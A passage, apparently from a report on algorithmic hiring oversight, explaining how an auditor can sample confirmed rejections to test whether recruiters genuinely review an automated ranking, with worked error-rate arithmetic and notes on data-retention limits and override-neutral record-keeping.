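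An auditor can also test past work by rereading a sample of the rejections that recruiters confirmed. If recruiters confirm all 4,000 marked applications without reading them, 500 of the rejections (12.5%) are wrong. If they catch 60% of those errors and reinstate some other applicants wrongly, they confirm 3,560 rejections, of which 200 (about 6%) are wrong. In a random sample of 200 confirmed rejections, a careful auditor would expect to find about 25 errors in the first case and 11 in the second, which is usually enough to tell them apart. At five minutes each, rereading the sample takes about 17 hours.

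This test needs no planted errors and works even if the company never recorded a change. But the auditor must know how accurate the ranking is before human review, because a very accurate ranking has few errors even if nobody checks it. The retailer must also still have the applications. Data protection law limits how long it may keep rejected candidates' applications, so the auditor may have only a few months to do the test.

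Record-keeping should also not discourage overrides. The software should record times, versions and decisions automatically, and any question a recruiter has to answer should be equally short whichever way she decides.
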